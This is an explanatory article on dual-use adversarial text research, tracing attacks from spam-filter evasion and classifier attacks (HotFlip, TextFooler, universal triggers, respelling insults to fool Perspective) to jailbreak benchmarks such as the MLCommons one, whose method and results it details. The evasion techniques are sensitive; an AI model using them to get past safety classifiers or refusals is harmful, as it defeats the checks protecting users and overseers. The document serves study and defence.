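# The dual use of adversarial text research: testing and evading language-model safeguards

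## What is adversarial text research, and why can it both test and defeat a safeguard?

Adversarial text research is the study of how to make a program that reads or writes text give the wrong answer. Much of the early work dealt with simple programs that sort text into categories. Much of the research now deals with the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, where a wrong answer may be instructions for something dangerous. Most people in the field look for weaknesses so that they can be fixed, but a method for finding a weakness can usually also be used to exploit it.

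*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a software library of the same name, gives a small example from a film review. A program for detecting sentiment labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. An automatic search then replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", and the program labelled the new sentence negative with 100% confidence, even though it is still clearly praise.

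The program's maker now knows what to repair, and can start by producing many such sentences, labelling them correctly, and training the program on them. Morris and colleagues tried this on a small program that had learned from 3,000 sentences of film reviews. Under the attack that found "spotless", the original version labelled 2% of sentences correctly. After training on the attack's output, it labelled 30% correctly, though its accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 77% to 62%. Someone who wants to slip a hostile review past the same program can learn what kind of word to write from the same pair of sentences, and needs no more information than the maker had.

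### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The program in this case is a text classifier, which assigns a label, such as spam or not spam, to a piece of text. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it often returns a confidence score with each label.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model errs where a person would not. The last part of that definition matters. Changing "perfect" to "terrible" would also flip the label, but then the classifier would be right. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the attack that produced the "spotless" sentence, and they state the condition formally. Let F be the classifier, X the original sentence and X′ the altered one. Let Sim be a score between 0 and 1 for how similar two sentences are in meaning and grammar, and let ε be the lowest similarity that the researcher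 will accept. A valid adversarial example satisfies

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

So the label has to change while the meaning stays the same. Since Sim is only a computer's estimate of meaning, Jin and colleagues also asked people to judge the label, meaning and grammar of samples of the altered sentences.

The defender wants the classifier's label to stay the same whichever synonyms an attacker swaps in. *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers against word swaps, aims to guarantee this mathematically for every version of a sentence that synonyms can produce. If each word in a twenty-word review has five synonyms, there are 6²⁰ versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion, and an attacker needs only one that works. That is too many for anyone to read, so without a guarantee, the defender's best option is to search where an attacker would search.

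An attacker's search method depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's internal values, while black-box access is limited to its inputs and outputs. To choose which word of the film review to change, an attacker with white-box access can use the internal values to calculate how strongly each word affects the label. Jin and colleagues worked with black-box access, so they deleted words one at a time and measured how much the confidence score changed.

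Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain why researchers study both white-box and black-box attacks. White-box attacks assume the attacker has extensive access to the model, but they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks are more practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. The catalogue calls the many cases in between gray-box. The company behind a chatbot has white-box access to its own model, and its customers generally do not. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading its trained values.

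### Language models and their safeguards

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can respond to almost any request in ordinary language, so some people will ask it for help with fraud or weapons. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help.

Refusal training builds a safeguard into the model itself. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines similar requests too. A safety classifier is a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Developers can also limit who gets access to the model and monitor how they use it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), whose *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tests how well language models hold up under attack, expect systems with several models and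 controls to resist attacks better than a model on its own.

The connection with film reviews is closest for safety classifiers, which are text classifiers with the labels "harmful" and "harmless". Someone trying to misuse a model would want a way to reword a text that flips the label but keeps the meaning. A model trained to refuse harmful requests produces an answer rather than a label, but it also has to separate requests it should answer from those it should refuse, and unusual wording can make it misclassify a request.

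A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models a set of harmful requests, once in plain form and once reworked with known jailbreak techniques. On average, 11% of answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 19% for the reworked ones. However, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked requests than to the plain ones, and Maple and colleagues are not sure why. The models may be robust, may have failed to understand the reworked requests, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak.

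Red-teaming is attacking a system on purpose to find and fix its weaknesses. A red-teamer and a misuser may type exactly the same jailbreak into the same chatbot, but the red-teamer then writes a report on the weakness instead of using the chatbot's answer.

### What "dual use" means

Research that can both test and defeat a safeguard is usually called "dual use", a term that people in the field borrowed and have not used consistently. The term was used earlier in export law. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's 2021 regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes. The regulation lists items such as nuclear materials, lasers and computers, and exporters need permission to send them out of the Union.

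This civilian-military sense of "dual use" fits adversarial text badly. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam emails is a civilian using a civilian product, so the distinction does not separate harmful use from harmless use.

In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) set out to define dual use for researchers in language technology, and began by surveying them online from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey, nearly all of them in Europe or North America. The survey's draft definition covered any task that people could intentionally use for a harmful second purpose. A slight majority (56%) agreed with it, but most found it too vague, and some wanted to know what counted as a "task" or as "harmful".

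Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed ...". Because the reuse must be malicious, the definition excludes unintended harm, such as a translation program that reproduces gender stereotypes. It also excludes work whose main use is harmful. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, though not everyone would agree that its main use is harmful. A vote among forty-eight people is weak evidence of what a field thinks, but the definition is still useful because it covers the cases that worry people about jailbreaks.

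This definition awkwardly treats dual use as something people do. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) instead separate dual use from misuse. They read 80 papers on the security of language technology and recorded separately whether each discussed dual use and whether it discussed misuse. They do not argue for the distinction at length, but it follows from how they use the words. They use "dual use" to mean that the same technology can serve legitimate and illegitimate purposes, and "misuse" to mean that a malicious person turns a method or a piece of code to criminal ends. They read Kaffee and colleagues' "malicious reuse" as a definition of misuse.

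Their example from computer security is remote-desktop software, which technicians use to repair a computer from a distance and intruders use to keep access to a network they have broken into. The software is dual use even when no intruder is using it. Conversely, an author can warn that criminals might abuse a method without considering what the method is good for. Of the papers, 37% raised misuse and none discussed dual use, a difference that would have been lost if both were recorded under one heading.

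It seems best to distinguish dual use from misuse. Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, while misuse means intentionally using it for harm.

### A paper, a program and a list of working attacks

Suppose a researcher finds that a sentiment classifier relies too heavily on single adjectives. The researcher could publish a paper that describes the weakness and gives some figures, write a program that searches for such weaknesses in any classifier a user connects to it (roughly what *TextAttack* offers), or release a list of a thousand altered reviews, each known to flip the classifier's label.

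Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use treats all of these alike, because the researcher meant no harm by any of them and a malicious person could reuse any of them. The list fits a little less well than the rest, since the definition excludes work whose main use is harmful and the obvious use of a working attack is to attack something. But a maker who uses the list to test the next version of the classifier is also using it for its main purpose, so the exclusion does not clearly apply. A bigger limitation is that the definition only sorts work into dual use or not, and nearly all work in this field is dual use. Lent and colleagues make the same complaint about the checklist that accompanies the definition.

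The paper, the program and the list do differ in how much work they leave for a misuser. A reader of the paper must build an attack, someone with the program must connect it to a target and run it, and someone with the list only has to copy and paste. Maple and colleagues propose a test along these lines, based on whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it.

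Turning a published paper into a working attack can take considerable work. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents a class of attacks that succeeded against the safeguards of deployed commercial systems, but it leaves out details that an attacker would need. The researchers tested whether the omission mattered by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the method from the public paper, and concluded that doing so would require substantial further research and development. This is better evidence than an author's guess, but it comes from one group of engineers, and a determined misuser might have more time or different skills.

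A published description can also become easier to turn into a tool over time. *Paper2Skill* (2026) converts methods from public jailbreak papers into reusable tests, so that safety researchers need not rebuild each one by hand. According to its own risk statement, this may also make attacks easier to reproduce and to run in batches. Researchers who published only a description some years ago, expecting the work of implementing it to deter casual misuse, could hardly have planned for a program that automates that work.

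Researchers defend releasing programs by pointing to what would happen if they didn't. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, accepts that malicious people can use it to scan for weaknesses, but argues that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, only malicious actors would have sophisticated ones. That is plausible for organised criminals, who can build or buy their own, but much less so for an individual with a grudge and only a few hours to spend. Lent and colleagues argue that withholding code also makes work for defenders, who have other duties and may not find the time to rebuild a method from a paper, while attackers will.

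Maple and colleagues published their attack categories, scoring rules and pooled results but withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, which authorised auditors can inspect under controlled conditions. They withheld this material partly because of the risk of misuse and partly because a developer who could see the prompts might train a model on them. The model would then score well without being any harder to attack in general.

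A list of attacks is not always more dangerous than a program that searches for them. The list stops working once a system's maker has blocked the attacks on it, whereas the program can look for new ones. But an old list keeps working against downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because the model's maker cannot recall or repair them.

### The question of balance

When does this research reduce harm on balance, and which choices about it change the answer? In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask a version of this question about AI research as a whole. Publication can help some people misuse a technology and help others protect against misuse. Which effect is larger depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether misusers would have discovered the same thing themselves. Publishing a software flaw often favours the defenders,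 but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI.

The film-review classifier gives some reason to take the warning seriously. A programmer can often fix a flaw in conventional software with a small correction, but Morris and colleagues' retrained classifier lost fifteen percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still mislabelled seven in ten sentences under attack. If that were typical of language-model safeguards, publicizing a weakness would help the people exploiting it more than the people repairing it. Whether it is typical is an empirical question that one small classifier from 2020 cannot settle.

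A count of broken safeguards does not show how much the research helps defenders. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) argues for valuing attacks by how much safer a model becomes when its developer uses them in training, and reports that this is only weakly related to how often the attacks succeed. An attack that often succeeds may therefore teach a developer very little. Researchers have little control over how easily a safeguard can be repaired or what misusers could work out alone, but they do choose which weaknesses they look for, how much they publish that would save misusers work, and whom they tell first.

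## How did researchers learn to fool text classifiers?

Spammers were fooling text classifiers before researchers had a theory of how to do it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recount in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that the first spam filters trained on examples worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Filter makers learned to detect these tricks, and the spammers switched to new ones.

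Over the next sixteen years, researchers turned such tricks into general methods, most of which solved a problem that an earlier method had left open. The classifiers they attacked were far simpler than today's language models, so the success rates are now only of historical interest, but the way researchers came to define the problem is more relevant today.

### Spam filters

Many early spam filters used naive Bayes, a method that gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate email. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. To get below the threshold, a spammer can remove words with high weights or add words with low ones.

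Dalvi and colleagues described this as a game in which both players face trade-offs. The spammer gains from every message that gets through, but each edit makes the message a slightly worse advertisement. The best strategy is therefore to find the edits that weaken the message least while bringing its total below the threshold, and to give up if even those would do more harm than getting through is worth. They simulated the game on emails from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of these. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add up to twenty words to each message, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

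They then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy by estimating how likely it is that an innocent-looking message began as more obvious spam and was edited. It missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, and blocked at most one legitimate email. These results are good, but they depend on the filter's maker knowing how undesirable each edit is to the spammer, and on the spammer not having noticed the new filter. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. Words that the spammer overused stopped looking innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

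The simulated spammer also knew every weight in the filter, which real spammers rarely do. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much a spammer could learn by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones got through. They proved that such test messages are enough to defeat any filter that adds up weights for the words present. If every edit counts equally, the spammer can always find a disguise that needs at most twice as many edits as the best possible one, and the number of test messages required grows only polynomially with the number of words the filter knows. On real email their method did better than the guarantee, coming within 17% of the best disguise more than half the time.

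In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words backfired, because so much spam already contained random words that the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. With a good source of such words, a spammer could get half of the blocked spam past either filter by adding fewer than 150 words to each message, without sending any test messages.

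With test messages, the number of words needed fell to 29 for the naive Bayes filter and 9 for the other filter, although finding such short lists took more than 60,000 tests. The second filter was more accurate in ordinary use, missing 31% less spam, but it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed only a few. Lowd and Meek found no effective remedy except retraining the filter often.

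### The problem stated formally

In the spam studies, the spammer's costs kept the message from changing too much. Later researchers mostly used fixed limits instead, such as the minimum similarity score that Jin and colleagues required. In general, given a text x that the classifier f labels correctly, the attacker looks for an altered text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x), and C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′) are all true.

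Each C is a constraint, a yes-or-no test of the altered text x′. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints into four kinds. An attacker may need x′ to keep the meaning of the original text x, to be grammatical, to differ from x in only a few characters, or to show a human reader no sign of tampering.

A small sentiment classifier can show how an attack works. Suppose it gives "dull" a weight of −2.0, "slow" −0.9 and "clever" +1.2, ignores all other words, and adds a constant of +0.3 (the bias) to every review's score. It then uses the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) to convert the total score s into the probability that the review is positive, which is above one half when s is above zero.

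The review "Dull but clever" scores −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.5. Its probability of being positive is about 0.38, so the label is negative. If the attacker replaces "dull" with "slow", the score becomes −0.9 + 1.2 + 0.3 = +0.6. The probability rises to about 0.65, and the label flips to positive.

An attacker with white-box access can predict this result without trying the swap. Replacing word a with word b changes the score by the weight of b minus the weight of a, which here is −0.9 − (−2.0) = +1.1, more than the 0.5 needed to reach zero. A word's weight is also its gradient, the rate at which the score changes as more of that word goes into the review. The gradient is the same for every review in a linear classifier like this one, but in a neural network a word's effect depends on the words around it. The attacker must therefore recalculate the gradient for each text, and it provides only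 an estimate of a swap's effect.

The gradient doesn't indicate whether a swap preserves the text's meaning. In the example, replacing "dull" with "clever" has the largest effect, adding 3.2 to the score and producing "Clever but clever". This flips the label, but it also reverses the opinion in the review. A constraint on meaning has to exclude that swap and still allow "slow".

Attacks on image classifiers came first. A photograph is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can follow the gradient and change every pixel by a tiny amount, and the result looks the same to a person. Text is discrete, so there is no word one per cent of the way from "dull" to "slow", and a reader can see any change the attacker makes. The attacker therefore has to search for whole words or characters to swap.

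### Searching with the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to make this search fast. Their method estimates how much each possible swap would increase the classifier's loss, a number that is higher the less probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If J is the loss, and x_a is 1 when character or word a stands at a given position and 0 otherwise, the estimate for replacing a with b is

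∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a.

For "Dull but clever", with the usual logarithmic loss, this gives 0.38 × 1.1, or about 0.42. That is lower than the true increase of about 0.56, but it has the right sign and would rank the available swaps correctly, which is enough for the search. One gradient calculation scores every possible swap, whereas an attacker without the gradient would have to run the classifier separately for each. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps a few of the most promising altered texts and extends each of them, recalculating the gradient at every step.

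Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a neural network that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. In an article about the Soweto township's hundredth birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" moved the label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles by changing at most a tenth of the characters, counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. The changes hardly affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

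Fooling classifiers by swapping whole words was much harder. A reader can understand a word despite a typing error, but a different word often changes the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words were close in meaning and belonged to the same part of speech, and they did not replace words such as "the". Under these rules, and with at most two swaps per review, they could change the classifier's label for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. They concluded that such examples were a smaller threat to classifiers that read whole words.

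### One phrase for every review

HotFlip has to search again for every new text, and each search needs white-box access. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a single phrase that would work on any text. They started with the word "the" repeated as a filler phrase and put it in front of a batch of positive film reviews. They then used the average gradient over the batch to replace the phrase's words with others that made the label "negative" more likely, and repeated this until the phrase stopped improving. They excluded words that express sentiment because the search could otherwise have returned an insult.

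The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words to the start of positive reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

As Wallace and colleagues point out, a trigger like this makes attacks easier. Finding it takes skill and access to a model, but using it takes neither, and anyone who has the phrase can pass it on. Attackers may not even need to search on the target model, because some of the triggers transferred strongly to models that weren't used in the search. One experiment used classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. For pairs where the second sentence does follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut the accuracy of a model not used in the search from 91% to 0.5%.

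The same result was useful to the people who build such classifiers. Because one word worked on nearly every pair of sentences, it revealed a general weakness in the models rather than an isolated error. Wallace and colleagues traced this weakness to known biases in the dataset used to train all of the models.

The triggers' obvious weakness was that they made no sense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), a later paper that looks for more natural phrases, notes that simple checks can detect the original ones.

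### Synonyms without internal access

TextFooler, a black-box attack by Jin and colleagues, doesn't use gradients, but the attacker must see the classifier's confidence score as well as its label. The attack ranks the words of a text by importance by deleting each in turn. It then collects up to fifty near-synonyms for the most important word and discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the estimated meaning of the sentence too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, it picks whichever of those keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it makes the swap that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

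The most prominent target was BERT, then one of the strongest models for classifying text. Jin and colleagues reduced its accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six, with an average of 166 queries per review. On news topics, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%. Ranking the words first was essential. When TextFooler chose the same share of words at random, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the film reviews correctly.

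The altered texts usually fooled only the classifier they were written to fool. When Jin and colleagues tested longer film reviews that had fooled one classifier on two others, those classifiers still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. An attacker using synonyms therefore often had to start again for each new model, whereas Wallace and colleagues' triggers could carry over to other models almost unchanged.

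### A common toolkit

By 2020 there were many such attacks but no good way to compare them, because each had its own code and researchers had tested them on different texts and classifiers. The *TextAttack* library addressed this by treating every attack as a search with four parts. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks in this form, including the two below.

| Part | What it settles | HotFlip (word swaps) | TextFooler |
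|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | When an attack has succeeded | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Constraints | Which altered texts are acceptable | Similar words, same part of speech, few changes | Similar words, same part of speech, similar sentence |
| Transformation | Which changes are available | Swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps with near-synonyms |
| Search method | Which changes to try, and in what order | Extend several promising versions at once | Take the most important word first and keep the best swap |

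Most new attacks reused existing parts and added one or two of their own. Researchers could now change one part without changing the others. Replacing TextFooler's goal, for example, turns it into an attack that tries to change every word of a translation program's output. Researchers could also study why one attack had a higher success rate than another, and the answer reflected poorly on the field.

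### Did the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack can succeed more often because it searches better or because it accepts worse texts. In re-evaluating earlier attacks, Morris and colleagues suspected that much of the reported success came from accepting worse texts. In one example from their study, TextFooler changed a film review's praise for a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT labelled the result negative, which is hard to call an error because the new wording is no longer praise.

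Jin and colleagues had checked whether their attack, TextFooler, preserved the meaning of the texts it altered. Human judges gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time, and rated the pairs 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues objected to the similarity question because people may well call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the remaining words reverse the meaning. They instead asked judges how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler scored 3.28, and an older attack that generated altered texts with a genetic algorithm scored 2.70.

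A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the altered texts, including kinds that people almost never make. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered film reviews could tell them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed that its changes preserved the meaning, and added the grammar checker. The attack's success rate against BERT on film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On four other datasets it fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Most of the drop came from the limit on how much a new word could differ from the old one. Removing that limit raised the success rate on film reviews to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar checker raised it by only one percentage point.

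They also ran the two search methods under identical constraints. The older genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's but needed at least forty times as many queries. TextFooler's search was therefore faster, but its higher published success rate had come from looser constraints.

The same doubt applies to later work. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports that its synonym attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, with far fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but acknowledges that some of the replacements are not synonyms. Ebrahimi and colleagues warned in 2017 that changing "good" to "bad" is not an attack, yet Shaw, Ansari and Ekin's *Adversarial natural language processing* (2025) uses a change from "excellent" to "terrible" to illustrate word-level attacks that supposedly keep the overall meaning.

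The same objection applies to the example that replaces "dull" with "slow". "Slow" is arguably a milder complaint, and someone who reads "Slow but clever" might reasonably think the reviewer liked the film. If so, the classifier's new label is correct and the swap is not an adversarial example.

Some attacks still succeed under strict constraints. In one, changing "film" to "films" in the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped the label from negative to positive, although the advice stayed the same. A success rate of one in ten is enough for an attacker who has many texts to choose from and needs only one to work.

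How strict the constraints should be depends on the attacker. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who shares an illegal copy of a document with readers who know it has been altered and don't mind. A spammer can also accept bad grammar as long as the message still sells the product. For attackers like these, Dalvi and colleagues' older approach, which weighs each edit against what the spammer loses by making it, is probably more realistic than applying one standard to every attacker.

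### Toxicity and hate-speech detectors

Fooling a classifier that moderates online comments matters more than fooling one that analyzes film reviews. By 2017, researchers were publishing ways to evade moderation classifiers. In February of that year, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective, a system from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Wikipedia was already using it to study discussions among its editors, and *The New York Times* planned to use it to flag comments for human moderators.

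*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) tested nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration page. Small changes to the spelling and spacing of the abusive words reduced the phrases' toxicity scores from 79–91% to 2–20%, though a reader could still understand every insult. Spammers had been using much the same trick before 2004. A change that worked on a word in one phrase also tended to work on that word in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such changes. Perspective also gave high scores to phrases that were no longer insults. When the researchers negated the phrases to say that people were not stupid, the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

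Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences and acknowledged the limits of the first two. Developers could train the system on altered versions of abusive words, but could hardly cover every variant. They could run a spelling checker first, but this risked more false alarms. They could also temporarily block users whose comments the system repeatedly rejected, since an attacker usually needs several attempts. Blocking would slow someone experimenting on a news site, but it would not stop anyone from practising on a public demonstration page, as the researchers had done.

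Researchers gave hate-speech detectors similar scrutiny in 2018, in work such as *All You Need is "Love"*. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) reviews ways of bypassing these detectors. It describes a 2018 evaluation in which the features that marked hate speech varied between datasets, and concludes that defenders need finer definitions of hate speech that account for context. The review also describes political activists in China who replace censored keywords with words that sound the same, so that automatic filters on the social network Weibo miss them. In this case the people evading the classifier have the better cause, and making the filter more robust would help the censor.

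Researchers knew early on that their work could help the wrong people. Lowd and Meek admitted in 2005 that solving spammers' problems might seem counterproductive, but argued that people must find a classifier's weaknesses before they can fix them. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), which made triggers harder to spot, included a statement acknowledging the potential for misuse. The statement compared publishing the attacks to hackers exposing software bugs, and added that the attacks had not targeted any real-world system.

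The comparison with software bugs works only if someone fixes the weakness. Perspective's record on this is mixed. According to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020), the system had improved greatly in the three years since its release, in response to criticism. But in *Critical Perspectives* (2023), Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins tested an updated version on a new set of adversarial comments and still found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language.

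## How does a method for fooling classifiers become a test of a language model?

An attack on a text classifier has a goal, a set of changes to try, a way of searching through them and a success rate. Attacks on language models have the same parts. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers, describes automated attacks on language models as searches through possible prompts, and breaks them into parts much as *TextAttack* does for attacks on classifiers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues extended gradient-guided search, the idea behind HotFlip, from classifiers to language models.

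A successful attack is harder to recognize on a language model than on a classifier, because a language model writes text instead of choosing a label. Suppose a cinema has a chatbot that must not reveal how films end. Asked about an ending, the chatbot might refuse, give it away, make up a false one, or decline and then drop a hint. A program can check a sentiment label against the label that a person gave, but a judge has to read the chatbot's answer and decide whether it counts as a failure. The judge is usually another language model, because a test can produce many thousands of answers.

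The requirement to preserve the input's meaning also changes. An altered film review has to remain positive, or the classifier would be right to call it negative. The chatbot should never reveal an ending, whatever the user types, so an attacker can rewrite the question completely as long as the answer would serve the same aim. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that this removes the natural limit on how an attacker may change the input. Some limit is still necessary, because a user who types out the ending and asks the chatbot to repeat it gets the forbidden text but learns nothing. Rando and colleagues note that researchers have no common standard for ruling out such trivial attacks.

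### Red-teaming by people and by models

Developers were attacking their own language models in this way before ChatGPT appeared. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people try to draw harmful answers from models built by the AI company Anthropic, and released the 38,961 attacks for others to study. They compared models of three sizes and four types. Among models trained with human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer, the larger ones were harder to attack. The other three types, including a plain model and one only instructed to be harmless, did not become harder to attack with size.

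Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, automated the attack by having one language model write questions for another. A classifier scored the replies, and training rewarded the first model for questions that drew offensive ones. This is much cheaper than paying people, but it can find only what the classifier recognizes. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, observe that such classifiers learn from existing datasets, which cover only some kinds of offensive reply. Human testers have a different bias. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, some people with limited time kept returning to the same topic because it was an easy way to get harmful answers.

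### The steps of a test

To compare models, a developer therefore has to fix the requests, attacks and judge in advance. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026 for the industry consortium MLCommons, is a good example because it documents every step.

The tester begins by choosing categories of harm. Maple and colleagues used eleven of the twelve categories in an MLCommons safety standard, including violent crime, weapons, privacy and hate. They left out specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, because the standard requires only a disclaimer for it, and someone who uses a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers.

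Next, the tester needs seed requests, which ask for something harmful in plain words. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 existing prompts and ran them on twelve models. They kept the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, which showed that the requests could lead to harm. Of these, they preferred the ones that most models had handled safely, since an attack can only break a safeguard that works. Two reviewers then picked 24 seeds for each category, or 264 in all. This is a sensible way to find requests worth attacking, but the resulting rates do not estimate how often models fail on harmful requests in general.

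Poorly chosen seed requests can invalidate a test before any attack begins, because a model isn't failing when it answers a request that doesn't clearly break the rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported high success rates even without a jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

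The tester then submits every seed without any attack, as a baseline for how many unsafe answers the model gives anyway. When MLCommons introduced version 0.5 of the benchmark, it similarly said that nobody can tell whether a jailbreak has worked without a standard set of requests that models normally refuse.

MLCommons (2026) had criticized ad hoc jailbreak testing and proposed classifying attacks by how they get past a safeguard. Maple and colleagues then implemented twelve attacks from research papers and practitioners' reports, covering all eight categories in that classification, and kept the details private. Each attack rewrites a seed into a single message, with no follow-up. The researchers tuned each attack on three models, using about fifteen other requests. One of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also among the systems tested, so the benchmark may make it look more vulnerable than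 it is.

An automated system gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either score makes the answer unsafe. For the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counts. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it scores 0 for acceptance and 2 for help, so it counts as unsafe, even though a simple check for words of refusal would have missed it.

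The tester also has to check the judge's labels against human ones. Maple and colleagues collected 859 answers with human labels. Nine reviewers labelled the same 40 answers and agreed well on which were unsafe, with a reliability score of 0.88, but a single reviewer labelled the rest. Through this check, they found that the judge could not handle one of the twelve attacks, so they published results for only eleven.

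### What the benchmark found

Maple and colleagues chose popular open-weight models, using download counts, and tested eight: three with at most 31 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) and five larger ones. They report two main measures. The attack success rate is the share of answers under attack that the judge calls unsafe:

attack success rate = unsafe answers under attack ÷ all answers under attack.

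The Resilience Gap compares this with the baseline:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack.

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, a Resilience Gap of 7.57 percentage points. The results for each category, pooled across the eight systems, were as follows.

| Category of harm | Resilience Gap (points) | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
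|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
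| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

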